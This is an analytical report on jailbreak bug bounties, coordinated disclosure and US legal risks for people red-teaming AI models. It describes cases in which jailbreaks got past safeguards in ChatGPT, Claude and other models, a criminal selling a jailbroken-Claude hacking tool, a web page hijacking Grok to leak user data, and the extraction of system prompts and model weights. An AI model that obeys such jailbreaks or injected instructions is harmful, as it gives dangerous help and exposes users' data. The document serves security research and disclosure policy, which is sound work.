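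The headline figure exaggerates the gap between rewards for security flaws and jailbreaks, because $72,000 of it comes from bonuses for good reports and loyalty. The highest base payment is still the $100,000 that SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities* reported in 2025, and OpenAI reserves it for exceptional findings. Other critical flaws in ChatGPT earn at most $30,000, less than the $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak. The gap is bigger for the Safety Bug Bounty, which pays at most $7,500, about 4% of the top security reward.

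OpenAI probably pays less for jailbreaks than for security flaws partly because security flaws are easier to fix, especially when a reliable demonstration helps its engineers isolate the bug. The company gave a similar reason for excluding safety issues in 2023, and that reason still makes sense for the thousands of minor jailbreaks that people post online. It is a weaker reason to pay less for universal biology jailbreaks, which OpenAI now considers worth buying.

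Another possible reason is that different people bear the harm. A break-in at OpenAI's servers may lose the company secrets and customers, but if someone uses a jailbreak to make a pathogen, most of the victims will have no dealings with OpenAI. A company that considered only its own losses would pay too little to prevent harm to outsiders. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI also pays little for flaws that let someone hijack an agent, which harm its own customers.

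Supply also affects the price. People give away ordinary jailbreaks for free, while a serious flaw in a company's servers takes specialised skill to find and could interest other buyers. Universal biology jailbreaks of the best-defended models are also rare, so developers should price them more like server flaws.

### A researcher's expected pay

A researcher who had a 1% chance of winning OpenAI's $50,000 biology reward and spent 200 hours trying would earn an average of $500, or $2.50 an hour.

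The 1% could apply even to a fairly skilled researcher if only the first winner gets paid. OpenAI had that rule in April and didn't say in its July announcement whether it still applies. If 100 equally skilled people each have an independent 5% chance of finding a universal jailbreak, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99%. Each person is equally likely to be first, so each has about a 1% chance of being paid. OpenAI may also reward partial successes at its discretion, but a researcher can't count on that money.

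Anthropic's testers earned more on average, about $20 per estimated hour in the first bounty and about $15 in the public demo. These averages are misleading for most participants, because four of them shared all the money from the demo. A researcher who planned to spend 200 hours trying for OpenAI's reward would need an 8% chance of winning to expect $20 an hour.

The hourly pay might be much better for an expert. The UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. At that speed, $50,000 would work out to more than $8,000 an hour. But the institute has better tools and access than most bounty hunters, and its jailbreak might not have passed OpenAI's biology test.

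### Reputation, jobs and secrecy

Many participants have reasons other than money. Gray Swan offers training certificates and invites the best performers to work on real testing projects. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become "pretty competent" without years of experience. For a student hoping to enter the field, 200 hours at $2.50 an hour could be worthwhile if it led to a job.

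Secrecy terms reduce that benefit. OpenAI's confidentiality agreement for the GPT-5.5 programme covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a winner has little to show an employer and an academic can't publish the work. Gray Swan's private contests, some of which use models without safeguards, also require participants to sign confidentiality agreements.

Confidentiality can also prevent other developers from learning about a flaw, since someone who breaks GPT-5.6 may have found a flaw in a rival's model too. Anthropic's security bounty handles this better. The company asks researchers not to reveal a flaw until it gives written permission, but they are free to report similar flaws to other organisations.

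Secrecy is easier to justify for a biology jailbreak than for most software bugs, because the prompt may still work on other models after OpenAI has blocked it, and the answers themselves may be dangerous. Neither concern requires hiding that someone won. OpenAI could keep the prompts and answers confidential but let winners name themselves and alert other developers privately.

### Criminal buyers

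People who find jailbreaks could, at least in principle, sell them to criminals instead of to developers. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes research by the security company Cato Networks on a seller who goes by Trim. Trim posted a Claude jailbreaking guide on a Russian-language forum on 31 March 2026, and by 21 June was marketing a tool there that used jailbroken Claude to look for weaknesses in websites.

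Trim claimed to have paid a reseller on Telegram $4 for the key that gave access to Claude. Trim had already given away the jailbreak itself in the guide, and the first 50 testers also got the tool for free. Trim seems to have planned to attract an audience with free jailbreaks and then charge for a finished product.

Cato sees this case as an early sign of a broader trend, but one case can't show how large the trade is, and Cato sells protection against such attacks. The case suggests why ordinary jailbreaks might fetch low prices. Trim's guide recommended other models for requests that Claude refused, and buyers who can switch models have little reason to pay much to get past one company's safeguards.

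A universal jailbreak for biological weapons might be worth far more to a criminal than developers pay, but there is no public price for one. A bounty can still be effective without matching a criminal's offer, because most researchers would accept much less money to avoid helping with an attack or risking prison.

### Would higher rewards help?

*The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls for higher maximum rewards for the worst flaws, such as one that would let a model guide someone with no expertise through making a weapon of mass destruction. This would cost the developer little if such flaws are as rare as it hopes, because it pays only when someone finds one. Evidence from Google's software bounty also suggests that sharply raising rewards for the most serious flaws can redirect skilled people towards them, even if the total number of reports hardly changes.

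A reward of $500,000 would raise the expected pay in the earlier example from $2.50 to $25 an hour. If the developer then had twice as many equally skilled hunters searching and paid only the first to succeed, each hunter's chance would halve and the expected pay would fall to about $12.50 an hour.

OpenAI requires a flaw to work at least half the time in its programme for hijacked agents, which doesn't cover jailbreaks. The critique also calls for OpenAI to drop this requirement, because a terrorist needs only one successful jailbreak. The objection makes more sense for agents. If 1,000 agents read a malicious web page that works 10% of the time, it will hijack about 100 of them, but the person who found the flaw would not qualify for a reward.

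**Higher rewards can encourage people to wait.** A bounty hunter who expects rewards to rise may keep a jailbreak secret or save it for the next model's bounty. OpenAI reduced this problem for security flaws in November by applying its new rates to reports still awaiting a decision and topping up payments from the previous 30 days when the new rates were higher. It could promise the same for jailbreaks.

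**Duplicate claims are hard to settle.** If a company pays everyone who submits the same jailbreak, a finder could share it with ten friends and have each claim $50,000. If it pays only the first, someone who found the jailbreak independently but reported it second gets nothing. The company also decides what counts as the same flaw. Anthropic, for example, warned in May that it would probably close reports of certain flaws in its coding tool as duplicates if a broader repair already under way would fix them. That policy is reasonable, but a finder can't check such decisions from outside. The critique proposes that companies publish examples of accepted and rejected reports, with the dangerous details removed, which would help finders judge whether a programme treats them fairly.

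**Checking reports costs money too.** A larger prize attracts more speculative submissions, and AI makes them easy to write. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) reports that GitHub, which hosts software projects, split its bounty into public and private programmes in July 2026 after a surge in AI-generated reports.

Disproving a false jailbreak claim can take a lot of work. After a researcher announced a jailbreak of Fable 5, Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5. The rest contained only general information that was already public, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model for signs that anyone had obtained dangerous material. This work required the company's usage records and people who could judge the answers.

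**Paying for a dangerous answer can confirm that it is correct.** Someone who asks a jailbroken model how to make a toxin can't easily tell whether the instructions would work. If the developer pays the full reward, the person learns that the answer met an expert's standard. OpenAI limits this risk by using a fixed set of questions and vetting applicants. It could reduce the risk further by not telling unsuccessful applicants which of their answers passed, but this would make it harder for them to improve.

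The critique also suggests opening programmes to the public as far as possible and using language models to grade the submissions. For biology, the best reason to reject this idea is that an automatic grader open to anyone would let a criminal keep submitting weapons recipes until one passed. The idea is much safer for hijacked agents, where the grader only has to check whether the agent took a forbidden action.

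Most of these objections apply to large rewards that anyone can claim. They are weaker against a higher reward for vetted testers who answer the same fixed questions, because the developer can control how many people take part and what it confirms to them. OpenAI could therefore offer well over $50,000 in its private biology programme without taking on much more risk. It could test whether the money helps by raising the reward for one model and recording how many qualified people apply and how many hours they work.

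## Whom to tell about a flaw, and when to publish it

Applicants to OpenAI's biology bounty agree to keep their findings confidential. Most people who find a flaw in an AI model have signed no such agreement, so they have to decide for themselves whom to tell and whether to publish.

Some researchers keep their methods secret. In July 2026 Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous jailbreaker, claimed to have a universal jailbreak and decided to withhold it. Secrecy keeps a working method from criminals until someone else finds it, but it prevents outsiders from checking the claim. If the finder doesn't tell the developer either, the flaw stays unfixed.

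Other researchers publish immediately, often on X. The developer and attackers then learn about the flaw at the same time, so attackers can use it while the developer is still working on a fix.

Under coordinated disclosure, the usual compromise in software security, the finder tells the affected developers first and publishes after a fix or an agreed deadline. CERT/CC, a government-sponsored centre at Carnegie Mellon University that passes reports between finders and companies, normally allows 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90. AI researchers have borrowed the practice. *ACL 2025 Tutorial LLM Guardrails Security LLMSec* (2025) gives 30 to 90 days as the common range and says venues run by the Association for Computational Linguistics have required coordinated disclosure since April 2025.

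Someone who finds a flaw can also report it to a government. Amazon's chief executive did this with the Fable 5 bypass, according to press reports cited by the newsletter SIGNAL / NOISE.

### Why software researchers set deadlines

A developer that expects a flaw to stay secret has little reason to fix it quickly. The argument for a publication deadline is that the developer can fix the flaw and will do so sooner under threat of publication, that other people would find the flaw anyway, and that users can protect themselves once they know about it.

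In a hypothetical case, developers fix 60 of every 100 reported flaws within 90 days if nobody sets a deadline, and 90 of them if the finder threatens to publish when the 90 days are up. The deadline cuts the number of unfixed flaws from 40 to 10, but those 10 become public instead of staying secret. It therefore reduces total harm as long as an unfixed flaw does less than four times as much damage when public as when secret.

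The number of flaws that stay open depends on whether developers can fix them and whether pressure makes them do so. Publishing an open flaw does more harm if attackers would not have found it anyway, or if users cannot protect themselves. In software, publication often makes an open flaw only modestly worse, because users can install an update, switch off a feature or disconnect a machine.

Software companies also seem to respond to pressure. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that vendors release patches sooner once a vulnerability is public. The length of the deadline matters too, since the average browser fix in Atefi and colleagues' data would have missed CERT/CC's deadline but met Project Zero's.

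### Can a developer fix a jailbreak in time?

In the Fable 5 case, experts disagreed about whether the flaw that Amazon found could be fixed. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic had hired, said it "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without destroying much of the model's value to defenders, SIGNAL / NOISE reported in mid-June. Anthropic said its retrained classifier then blocked the technique almost every time. Both may be right, since the retrained classifier also produced more false positives, the kind of drawback Moussouris had warned about.

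A deadline for fixing a software bug has a clear end point, because the patch either removes the bug or doesn't. For jailbreaks, the finder and the developer need to agree on what counts as a fix. Willison (2026), a programmer's blog, quotes Axios as saying that perfect resistance to jailbreaks may be impossible, so zero successes is an unreasonable standard. The finder and developer could instead agree on a maximum success rate, but verifying a low rate takes many attempts. To be 95% confident that a jailbreak now works less than 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 failed attempts in a row. A developer can run that test in minutes, but an outsider who sends 300 forbidden requests may lose their account.

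Developers can also fix one jailbreak while similar ones still work. Willison wondered whether Anthropic had ever dealt with a class of automated attacks published in 2023, and thought the company's classifiers were relevant to it. If a finder reports only one prompt, the developer can easily close the report without doing much. It would be better to report several variants and keep a few back to test the fix.

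The developer of an open-weight model cannot repair copies that people have already downloaded, however long researchers wait before publishing a flaw. Telling the developer first can still help it protect the next version and the copy it runs on its own servers.

### Does publication get jailbreaks fixed?

David Kuszmar, an independent researcher, found a ChatGPT jailbreak known as Time Bandit. He tried to contact OpenAI and officials but got no adequate response, EM360Tech reports, and he described weeks of distress because he could not get anyone to look at the evidence. CERT/CC eventually took up the case and published *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) on 30 January. The jailbreak still worked that morning, according to a BleepingComputer report relayed by SC Media. ChatGPT removed the offending prompts but answered them anyway.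 OpenAI thanked Kuszmar and said it was constantly working to make its models more robust.

Three months later the centre published a note on two jailbreaks that each worked on several companies' models with almost identical wording. Kuszmar had reported one, called Inception, and Jacob Liddle had reported the other. According to CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), the centre notified Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April. It published on 25 April, which gave the first five companies 50 days, Meta 38 and X 17. The note also lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but gives no date for notifying Microsoft.

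DeepSeek is the only company whose reply appears in the record. It answered on 27 March, three weeks after the notification, and disputed part of the evidence. The model had seemed to reveal its internal settings, but DeepSeek concluded that it had made them up. The company called the problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" rather than an architectural vulnerability, though it promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC's note accordingly lists DeepSeek as "not affected" by Inception, but also names it among the services that Inception affects. The two sides apparently agreed about what the model did, but not about whether to call it a vulnerability.

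CERT/CC says in its note that various companies sent statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks. It doesn't say which companies or when, and it marks the status of the other six as unknown, so readers can't tell whose model was safe on the day of publication.

The Inception case continued into 2026. In July Kuszmar published *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, describing flaws shared by nearly all major language models and calling on companies to slow deployment. On 5 December the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr reported his complaint about Anthropic in *Anthropic* (2026). According to the article, he had worked with CERT staff and found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He reported both to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". A few days before the company's stock market launch, he tried Inception again, and exactly the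 same prompts worked on Claude. He says that Anthropic did not answer his messages.

*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) dates the launch to 19 November, so the retest came about 20 months after CERT/CC first notified Anthropic of Inception. This account is secondhand and gives only one side. How much the retest proves depends on how many times Kuszmar tried. If a fix blocks a prompt 99% of the time, a success on the first attempt is strong evidence that the fix has failed, but one success in a hundred attempts is what we would expect.

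Anthropic has also replaced its models several times since March 2025. It may have fixed the jailbreak in the model it offered at the time and then released a new one without the fix, or it may have closed the report without fixing anything. CERT/CC judged both jailbreaks low in severity on their own, so a developer with limited staff could reasonably have fixed more dangerous ones first. But it should tell the finder that it has put off the fix, since someone who reads "resolved" will assume that the prompts no longer work.

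Companies can also be slow to fix flaws that expose users' data. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa, found that a web page could make xAI's assistant Grok send a user's chats and personal data to an attacker. xAI received the finding in June 2026, but Grok was still leaking data seven to twelve weeks later, when SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) appeared on 20 August. Related attacks also got past safety rules in Google's Gemini.

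| Flaw | Developer told | Reply | State of the fix | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time Bandit, in ChatGPT | Before 30 January 2025 | OpenAI thanked the finder | Still worked on the day of publication | 30 January 2025 |
| Inception and a second jailbreak, in several models | 6 March to 8 April 2025 | DeepSeek on 27 March; no other reply on record | CERT/CC reports changes but no dates | 25 April 2025 |
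| Inception, in Claude | 6 March 2025, by CERT/CC | Marked "resolved", according to Kuszmar | Worked again in November 2026, according to Kuszmar | Complaint reported 5 December 2026 |
| Data theft through Grok | June 2026 | None reported | Still open around 20 August 2026 | August 2026 |

Jailbreaks often keep working after they are published. Computer scientists at Ben-Gurion University found that one technique still worked on many leading models more than seven months after its discovery, Futurism reports. The security firm Kela got a well-known older jailbreak to work on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-VL, according to SecurityWeek. Publication had given every developer the chance to test for these jailbreaks, but some evidently hadn't tested for them or hadn't managed to fix them.

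These cases show that publication doesn't guarantee a repair, but they can't show how often it helps, because ignored jailbreaks make the news and those a developer fixes quietly within a week rarely do. Arora and colleagues could compare software flaws before and after they became public. To do the same for jailbreaks, someone would have to log each report and retest the jailbreak at fixed intervals, whether or not the finder published it. A coordinator such as CERT/CC would be well placed to do this.

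Publication may put less pressure on AI developers because most of the people a jailbreak endangers are not their customers. The Grok case weakens this explanation, though, because the victims were Grok's own users and xAI still took more than seven weeks.

### Does keeping quiet protect anyone?

Delaying publication does little harm if nobody else is likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. The chance that someone else finds the flaw during a 90-day wait is about 1.5% at a rediscovery rate of 6% a year and about 17% at 6% a month, so even at the higher rate the developer would probably have the full 90 days before anyone else found it.

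However, attackers don't need the particular jailbreak that someone is keeping secret if they can find another that gives the same harmful help. CNAS reports that a skilled team at the UK institute broke GPT-5.5 in six hours. When many such jailbreaks exist, publishing one more adds little to what skilled attackers can do.

Publishing a jailbreak can add a lot to what unskilled people can do. Antipov (2026) reports in *Кому Claude, а кому — соучастник* that after the Russian-speaking seller known as Trim posted a way around Claude's restrictions, other cybercriminals began testing and spreading it. Most of them had presumably not found such a method themselves. The defence that someone would have found the method anyway is therefore weaker than it sounds, because that person is usually an expert, and publication gives the method to everyone else.

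People can sometimes protect themselves from an AI flaw once it is published. A Grok user who hears about the data theft can stop asking the assistant to summarise strangers' web pages, and a company that has built an agent on a vulnerable model can disconnect it from customers' accounts. The argument for disclosing software flaws applies well to these AI flaws, because keeping them secret for long leaves users exposed without knowing it.

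The case for a publication deadline is weaker for a jailbreak that unlocks help with weapons. The person typing the prompt is the attacker, and potential victims can't install anything to protect themselves. In the earlier calculation, the deadline did more good than harm if publication made an unfixed flaw less than four times as harmful. For a rare biology jailbreak that a novice could copy and paste, publication might increase the harm by far more than that.

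A finder can also publish some details of a flaw and withhold others. The finder of a weapons jailbreak, for example, can announce after 90 days that the flaw exists, which versions it affects, how often it works, when the developer heard about it and what the developer replied, while keeping the prompt private. This still embarrasses a slow developer and warns business customers. It also gives attackers a reason to look for the flaw, but helps them far less than publishing the prompt would.

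A partial announcement requires readers to trust the finder, as they do with Pliny's claim. A government institute or a coordinator could solve this problem by running the prompt and confirming the result. The ordinary deadline, with details published at the end, makes more sense for hijacked agents because users can act on a warning. A shorter wait makes sense if criminals are already using the flaw.

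### Reporting one flaw to three developers

Reaching the right people is often the hardest part of reporting a flaw. Many AI companies have no reporting channel, and where channels exist, many researchers don't know about them. For their FLARE-AI study, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent reporting systems from AI developers, security agencies and AI incident databases. They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to were unaware of the existing options, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic, and fewer still knew about coordinators such as CERT/CC. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason so many jailbreaks end up on social media.

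Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT and wants to tell all three developers. The figures below come from the FLARE-AI comparison.

| Form | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | 5 | 9 to 20 | Yes |
| Google's AI vulnerability programme | 8 or 9 | 10 to 12 | No |
| OpenAI, through the bounty platform Bugcrowd | 4 | 7 | No |
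| OpenAI's form for reporting content | 6 to 9 | 12 to 15 | No |
| CERT/CC | 13 | 23 to 29 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17 to 30 | Yes |

The researcher first has to work out which form to use. Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, Google's programme sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere, and OpenAI has more than one channel that might cover the same flaw. A researcher who spends an afternoon reading the rules and reports the flaw to all three companies could still find that it is out of scope at each.

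The forms require between 17 and 23 answers in total, depending on which OpenAI channel the researcher picks, and much of the information is repeated. Adding CERT/CC brings the total to at least 30. The longest form in the comparison, at the security organisation MITRE, has 53 fields, while OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has seven. A short form makes people more likely to report, but staff may then have to write back for the details needed to reproduce the problem. Most systems have a field for the model's name, but the version and route of access go in an open text box, if they are collected at all.

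Of the 12 systems, only Anthropic's, CERT/CC's and the AI Incident Database's accept anonymous reports. Anonymity matters to a researcher who fears losing an account or a job offer, or being sued. But a developer can't easily ask an anonymous researcher for another example, or pay them. In this example, the researcher could stay anonymous with Anthropic but would have to give a name to Google and OpenAI.

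Only the CERT/CC and Google forms collect information on whether the finder has already made the flaw public or is about to. Staff who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know this because it determines how fast they must act. A developer using any of the other forms might leave a report in a queue for a month and then discover that the finder had planned to publish after a week.

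Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the same flaw probably affects both. If the researcher gives up after filling in the first company's form, the other two may never hear about the jailbreak. If the researcher files all three reports, nobody is responsible for coordinating them, and the companies that respond may each propose a different publication date.

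### One form for several developers

FLARE-AI would let the researcher write the report once. The form starts with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which sections follow, so a person reporting an accidental error doesn't have to fill in a section about attackers.

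The last question is there because possessing or sending the evidence in such a case can be a crime. FLARE-AI directs these reporters to the proper authorities instead of taking their reports. Of the 12 existing systems, only the AI Incident Database gives guidance on this.

For the jailbreak in the example, the researcher would select Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as the affected systems. The software would then suggest the three developers as recipients, along with suitable coordinators and incident databases, and the researcher would choose which of them to send the report to. Each recipient would receive the same file in a format its own software can read. People who prefer to contact developers themselves can download the report and send it only to them.

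Only six fields are required, about a third of the minimum total for the three separate forms. A researcher writing a thorough report may still fill in 30 fields, but only once.

Security researchers tested early versions of the form by reporting real flaws they had already found, and the team fixed problems such as unclear terms and questions with no "unknown" option. These tests are useful evidence about whether people can fill in the form, but they didn't measure whether more flaws reach developers or whether developers repair them sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave both questions to future research. The developers they consulted were all American or Canadian companies, although old jailbreaks have also worked on Chinese models, many of which anyone can download.

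Easier reporting could also increase the number of junk reports. If one click sends a false, AI-written report to ten organisations and each spends an hour checking it, the sender has wasted ten hours of expert time. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the distribution system if it lacks access controls. Those controls might require senders to build a record of valid reports before they can contact many organisations at once, but this requirement would be hard to combine with anonymity.

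A shared form also wouldn't settle how each company handles the report. Staff at Google and OpenAI would still apply their own companies' rules to it, and someone would still have to persuade the three companies to agree on a date.

### A coordination centre and the risk of leaks

An earlier proposal gives that job to a new organisation, a Disclosure Coordination Center. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise the 2025 paper by 34 authors that calls for this center and for a standard AI flaw report. The report would cover the system, when it was tested, how to reproduce the flaw and which policy it violates. Because models respond differently from one attempt to the next, it would also include statistics on how often the bad output appears. Those statistics might have settled how well Inception still worked on Claude.

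The centre would pass each report to everyone who might need to act, including companies that build products on the model and websites that host copies of it. For sensitive flaws, it would also set the waiting period before publication and handle developers' requests for more time.

Those requests would be frequent, because a shared flaw isn't fully fixed until the slowest developer finishes its repair. If each developer has an independent 80% chance of finishing by the deadline, the chance that all of them finish is 51% for three developers and only 17% for eight, the number of services CERT/CC listed as vulnerable to Inception. Waiting for every developer would let the slowest one postpone publication indefinitely, while never waiting would regularly expose some developer's users. The centre could instead name the developers that had finished and withhold the method for a limited time,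 which would put pressure on those that hadn't.

The main objection to such a centre is that sharing a report also spreads the technique. Longpre and Appel themselves note that reporting a flaw before it is fixed is riskier when the flaw transfers between systems. Suppose each organisation that receives a working jailbreak has a 1% chance of leaking it. With three recipients, the chance of at least one leak is about 3%, and with 30 it is about 26%. A central store of unrepaired flaws would also attract hackers, which is why FLARE-AI keeps no copies of the reports it sends. Some recipients would also be competitors with a commercial interest in one another's weaknesses.

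The centre could reduce the risk by sharing less. Many recipients need to know only whether their own model is vulnerable, which the centre could find out by running the prompt itself. It would then send the working method to the developers whose models failed and a short warning to the companies that build on those models. This would work best for models the centre can reach through an ordinary account, and the centre would need each developer's permission to run forbidden prompts.

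In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, attacks on agents carried over much better from well-defended models to poorly defended ones than the other way. If jailbreaks behave the same way, a flaw in one of the best-defended models is worth a quick warning to the whole industry, despite the risk of sharing it widely. For a flaw in a poorly defended model, the centre could test other models first and tell only the developers whose models fail.

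The objection to telling rival developers about a jailbreak is weaker when it is already on social media. Criminals can read it there, so keeping it from those developers protects nobody. The objection is strongest for a universal weapons jailbreak that only one person knows, and in such cases the centre should start with the fewest recipients and the longest wait.

CERT/CC already does part of this work, and its 2025 notes show that developers will at least accept its reports. A new centre would need biologists and chemists as well as programmers, and enough independence to publish even when a large developer objects. Longpre and colleagues say that central bodies need rules that keep the trust of groups with competing interests. Funding is a difficulty because the companies most able to pay for a centre would also be asking it for extensions.

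## Laws that researchers may break, and exceptions for good faith

A coordination centre could ask each developer for permission before running forbidden prompts, but most outside researchers test without asking. Their legal risk depends on what they do. Running a forbidden prompt is usually a contract matter, but producing illegal content can be a serious crime whatever the reason. The two other laws that matter most in the United States are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which is the federal anti-hacking law, and section 1201 of copyright law, which forbids breaking digital locks.

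### Prompting a model against its terms of service

Developers' terms usually forbid customers from bypassing safeguards, so a researcher who tries a jailbreak violates the contract. The developer can close the account. It could also sue, but it would normally have to prove that the prompts cost it money.

A 2021 Supreme Court ruling made it harder to treat such a breach as hacking. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was supposed to use only for police work. The court ruled that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to open the database. Under the ruling, the law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, but not people who use an open part for a forbidden purpose.

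A customer who types a forbidden prompt into a chatbot is in much the same position as Van Buren. A developer could argue that its safeguards block some of the model's answers, much as a password blocks access to a folder. The court did not decide whether only technical barriers can put part of a computer off limits or whether written rules can too, so this argument might succeed, but it is weak for a service that accepts any text.

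In May 2022 the U.S. Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, sets three conditions. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, work in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings primarily to make that kind of system or its users safer. Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022) notes that prosecutors will also decline most cases in which someone only exceeded what a contract allowed.

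The department can withdraw this policy at any time, and state prosecutors don't have to follow it. Companies can also still sue, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini warned in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022). A company that sues under the CFAA usually has to show losses of at least $5,000 within a year, and the cost of responding to an intrusion can count. For example, if three engineers each spent 12 hours on an investigation at $150 an hour, the cost would be $5,400. The company would still have to show that the access was unauthorised, which is difficult after *Van Buren*.

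The policy protects security research, but much AI testing is about something else. A researcher who checks whether a chatbot steers Black tenants away from certain flats isn't looking for a security flaw. HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked the department to protect such work too. A jailbreak that unlocks help with cyberattacks is easier to describe as a security flaw, but the policy doesn't mention jailbreaks and may not cover them. The department later began revising its advice on disclosure programmes to encourage AI red teaming, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. Such advice helps organisations write rules for outside testers, but it doesn't give testers immunity.

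### Is a jailbreak a broken digital lock?

Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. A court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention. If every prompt in a test of 1,000 jailbreaks counted as a separate act, the researcher could owe between $200,000 and $2.5 million.

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the Copyright Office's advice, can exempt some uses from the ban. Jonathan Weiss, a petitioner in the 2024 round, asked for an exemption to study bias in AI models. HackerOne and the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection of security research, wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too. So did a group of academics including Longpre.

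Researchers did not get the exemption they sought. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) recommended refusal, mainly because the ban on circumventing access controls didn't seem to apply to the research. A password controls access to a work because the user has to supply a particular piece of information to get in. A safety filter requires no particular information, since an almost endless variety of ordinary prompts will pass it. A jailbreak prompt goes through the same process as any other prompt and produces a different result, without switching the filter off.

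One harder case for the office was a known attack that adds a string of seemingly random characters to a forbidden request. This looked more like traditional circumvention than a clever story does, but the office doubted that it disabled the model's safety training any more than other prompts do. Another was fine-tuning, which can also weaken that training. But this sometimes happens by accident, when a customer trains a model on harmless examples, so the training works poorly as an access control.

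The office also worried that an exemption could imply that anyone it didn't cover was breaking the law. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* reported that the office's general counsel, Suzanne Wilson, said the refusal was not a judgement on the value of the research.

For most jailbreakers, the Copyright Office's reasoning is more useful than a narrow exemption would have been, because it doesn't depend on their motives or employer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that works with the Hacking Policy Council, says researchers can cite it if a company threatens them under section 1201. But an exemption would have been a regulation, while the reasoning is only the office's interpretation of the law, and a judge can disagree with it. The office also looked only at models that companies run on their own servers, and called the evidence on some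 points thin. The center adds that breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security is probably still illegal.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) sets the deadlines for the round now under way: 7 December 2026 for supporters of new exemptions, 22 February 2027 for opponents and 22 March 2027 for replies. New exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) names six of the ten proposed classes, including captioning, video games and smart televisions, and none of the six concerns AI testing.

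The Copyright Office plans to renew the existing exemption for good-faith security research, which requires a lawfully acquired device or the permission of the system's owner. It could help someone who takes apart a household robot they have bought, but it does little for someone testing a chatbot on its developer's servers. In 2024 NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, suggested reading "security flaw" broadly enough to include discriminatory answers. The Copyright Office declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to expand that exemption.

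### Opening a new account after a ban

A banned researcher can often return with another email address and credit card. The Copyright Office found that this doesn't break section 1201, because a person who logs in with valid details hasn't bypassed the login system. Most district courts that have considered the question agree. Hacking the login system to steal a password would count as bypassing it. The office took a similar view of rate limits, which cap how many prompts a user can send in a given time. A script that pauses between prompts complies with the limit, and even switching internet addresses probably isn't circumvention.

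The CFAA is the greater danger here. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court held that a company did not break the law merely by violating Facebook's terms, but did when it continued after Facebook sent a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address. The Justice Department's policy similarly treats someone who has received and understood a clear written demand to stop as no longer authorised.

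An automated email that closes an account is ambiguous, because it may say only that the user broke a policy, without forbidding the person to come back. A letter from the company's lawyers that bars all further use is much clearer, and a researcher who opens a new account after receiving one takes a serious legal risk. Using a false identity or someone else's credit card could add a fraud charge.

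### Extracting data and model internals

The legal risk of extraction depends on what the researcher extracts and where it comes from. In 2024 a team recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 by sending queries through the ordinary interface. Breaking into a server to copy the same weights would be hacking.

System prompts are the most disputed case under section 1201. NTIA argued that if a developer has trained a model not to reveal its system prompt, a jailbreak that extracts the prompt does circumvent an access control. NTIA has a point, since the prompt is text that someone wrote and that users normally can't see. The Copyright Office disagreed, for the same reasons it gave for other jailbreaks. A court that sided with NTIA could treat extracting a secret system prompt more harshly than a jailbreak that produced weapons instructions, because section 1201 protects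 copyrighted works rather than public safety.

Researchers may also break trade secret law. Under federal law, reverse engineering is not in itself an improper way to learn a secret, but lying to get access or breaking a promise of secrecy can be. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors, sued its rival Pathway Medical under trade secret law, the CFAA and section 1201. It alleged that someone at Pathway had posed as a medical professional to get access and then used prompts to extract the assistant's hidden instructions.

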